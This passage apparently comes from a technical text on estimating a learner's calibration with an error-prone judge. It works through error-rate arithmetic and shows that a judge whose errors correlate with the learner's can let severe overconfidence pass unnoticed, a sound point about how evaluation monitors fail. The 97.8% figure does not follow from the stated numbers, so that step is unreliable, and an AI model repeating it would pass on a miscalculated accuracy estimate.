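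The argument against this method is that it becomes unreliable at high confidence, where people are most likely to act without checking. Suppose the learner says 99% and is right 99% of the time. A judge that errs on 10% of answers will mark 10.8% of them wrong, but only about one in twelve of those is a real mistake. If the judge errs on 11% and the supervisor assumes 10%, the formula puts the learner's accuracy at 97.8%, so a perfectly calibrated learner appears overconfident. Measuring the judge's error rate to within one point would take about 3,460 verified answers, while checking the learner directly to the same standard takes about 380, so at this confidence level it takes less work to leave the judge out.

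Both calculations assume that the judge's errors are random. If the judge passes wrong answers because it would have made the same mistakes, even severe overconfidence can go unnoticed. Suppose a judge passes every right answer and three-quarters of wrong ones. A learner that states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will then have a pass rate of 90%, which matches its stated confidence, so it has no reason to change.
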